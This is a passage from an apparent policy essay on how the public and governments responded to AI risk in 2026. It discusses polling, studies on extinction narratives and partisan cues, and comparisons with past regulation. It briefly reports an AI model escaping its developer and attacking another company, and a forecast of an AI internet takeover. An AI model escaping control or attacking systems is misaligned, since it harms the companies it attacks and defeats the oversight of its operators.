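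Those figures overstate the political pressure. A person can tell a pollster that they are somewhat concerned about extinction and then vote on prices or immigration. People who said "too fast" could also have been thinking of jobs, faked videos or a nearby data centre. Still, a government that wanted to require safety tests would have had the support of most of the public.

Some critics have argued that talk of extinction is harmful because it draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or treating people unfairly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic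 risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how worried they were.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people worried considerably more about present harms than about extinction. These findings are good evidence against the idea that the public worries less about one AI risk when it worries more about another. They are weaker evidence about governments, because a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has one less month to spend on fraud. A few headlines are also much less exposure than the news of September 2026.

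It is less clear whether reassurance from a president lowers concern. The closest good experiment tested policies other than AI. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal position on a policy, such as a higher minimum wage, and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans, particularly strong ones, tended to move towards whichever position they were told was his. On that evidence, his calling the danger a hoax could well make many of his supporters less worried.

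If Trump's hoax posts swayed Republicans, the effect was limited. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll, published 24 days after the first posts, thought AI was moving too fast. A single poll can't show what they would have said without the posts. People may also have firmer views about a technology they use every day than about a policy they have hardly considered.

### Quick by past standards, or too slow for AI?

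Governments responded quickly by the standards of everyday technology. The United States took 26 years to get from Hugh DeHaven's crash research to belts in all new cars, and 13 years passed between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol. The American government responded to Mythos in eight weeks. An optimist can add that societies seem to be learning, since Europe had a regulator in place within two weeks of the first public report of an escape, and inspectors, auditors and incident reports are all now being considered. These measures are modest, but so were the beginnings of most successful regulation.

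The fairer comparison, though, is with the first official steps in those earlier cases, some of which were also quick. An American committee reported on leaded petrol within two years of the refinery deaths of 1924, but the government then left most of the research to the industry, and the ban came seventy years later. The 2026 accord also relies heavily on the AI industry to police itself, so a fast first step is weak evidence that a remedy will follow soon.

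The faster AI improves, the further governments fall behind when they delay. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. At that rate, the eight months since the Mythos announcement brought about as much progress as sixteen months would have before.

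METR's figure covers one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Danger also doesn't rise in exact proportion to a model's test scores, and some of the progress helps defenders, as when Mythos found flaws that its users could then repair. The quick-learning reading is plausible for hacking, where both sides get better tools and most damage can be repaired, and the response to Mythos is decent evidence for it.

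On loss of control, the view that governments acted slowly is more convincing. By December, eight months had passed since Mythos and nearly five since a model had escaped and attacked another company. Still, no US federal law required developers to report such an escape, although a California law in force since January required reports of some serious incidents. Europe was still working out whether its own law applied. A duty to report escapes is among the easiest measures to ask for. If Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover within six to twelve months of September is roughly right, governments had spent almost half of the shorter period on voluntary accords, a task force and requests for information.
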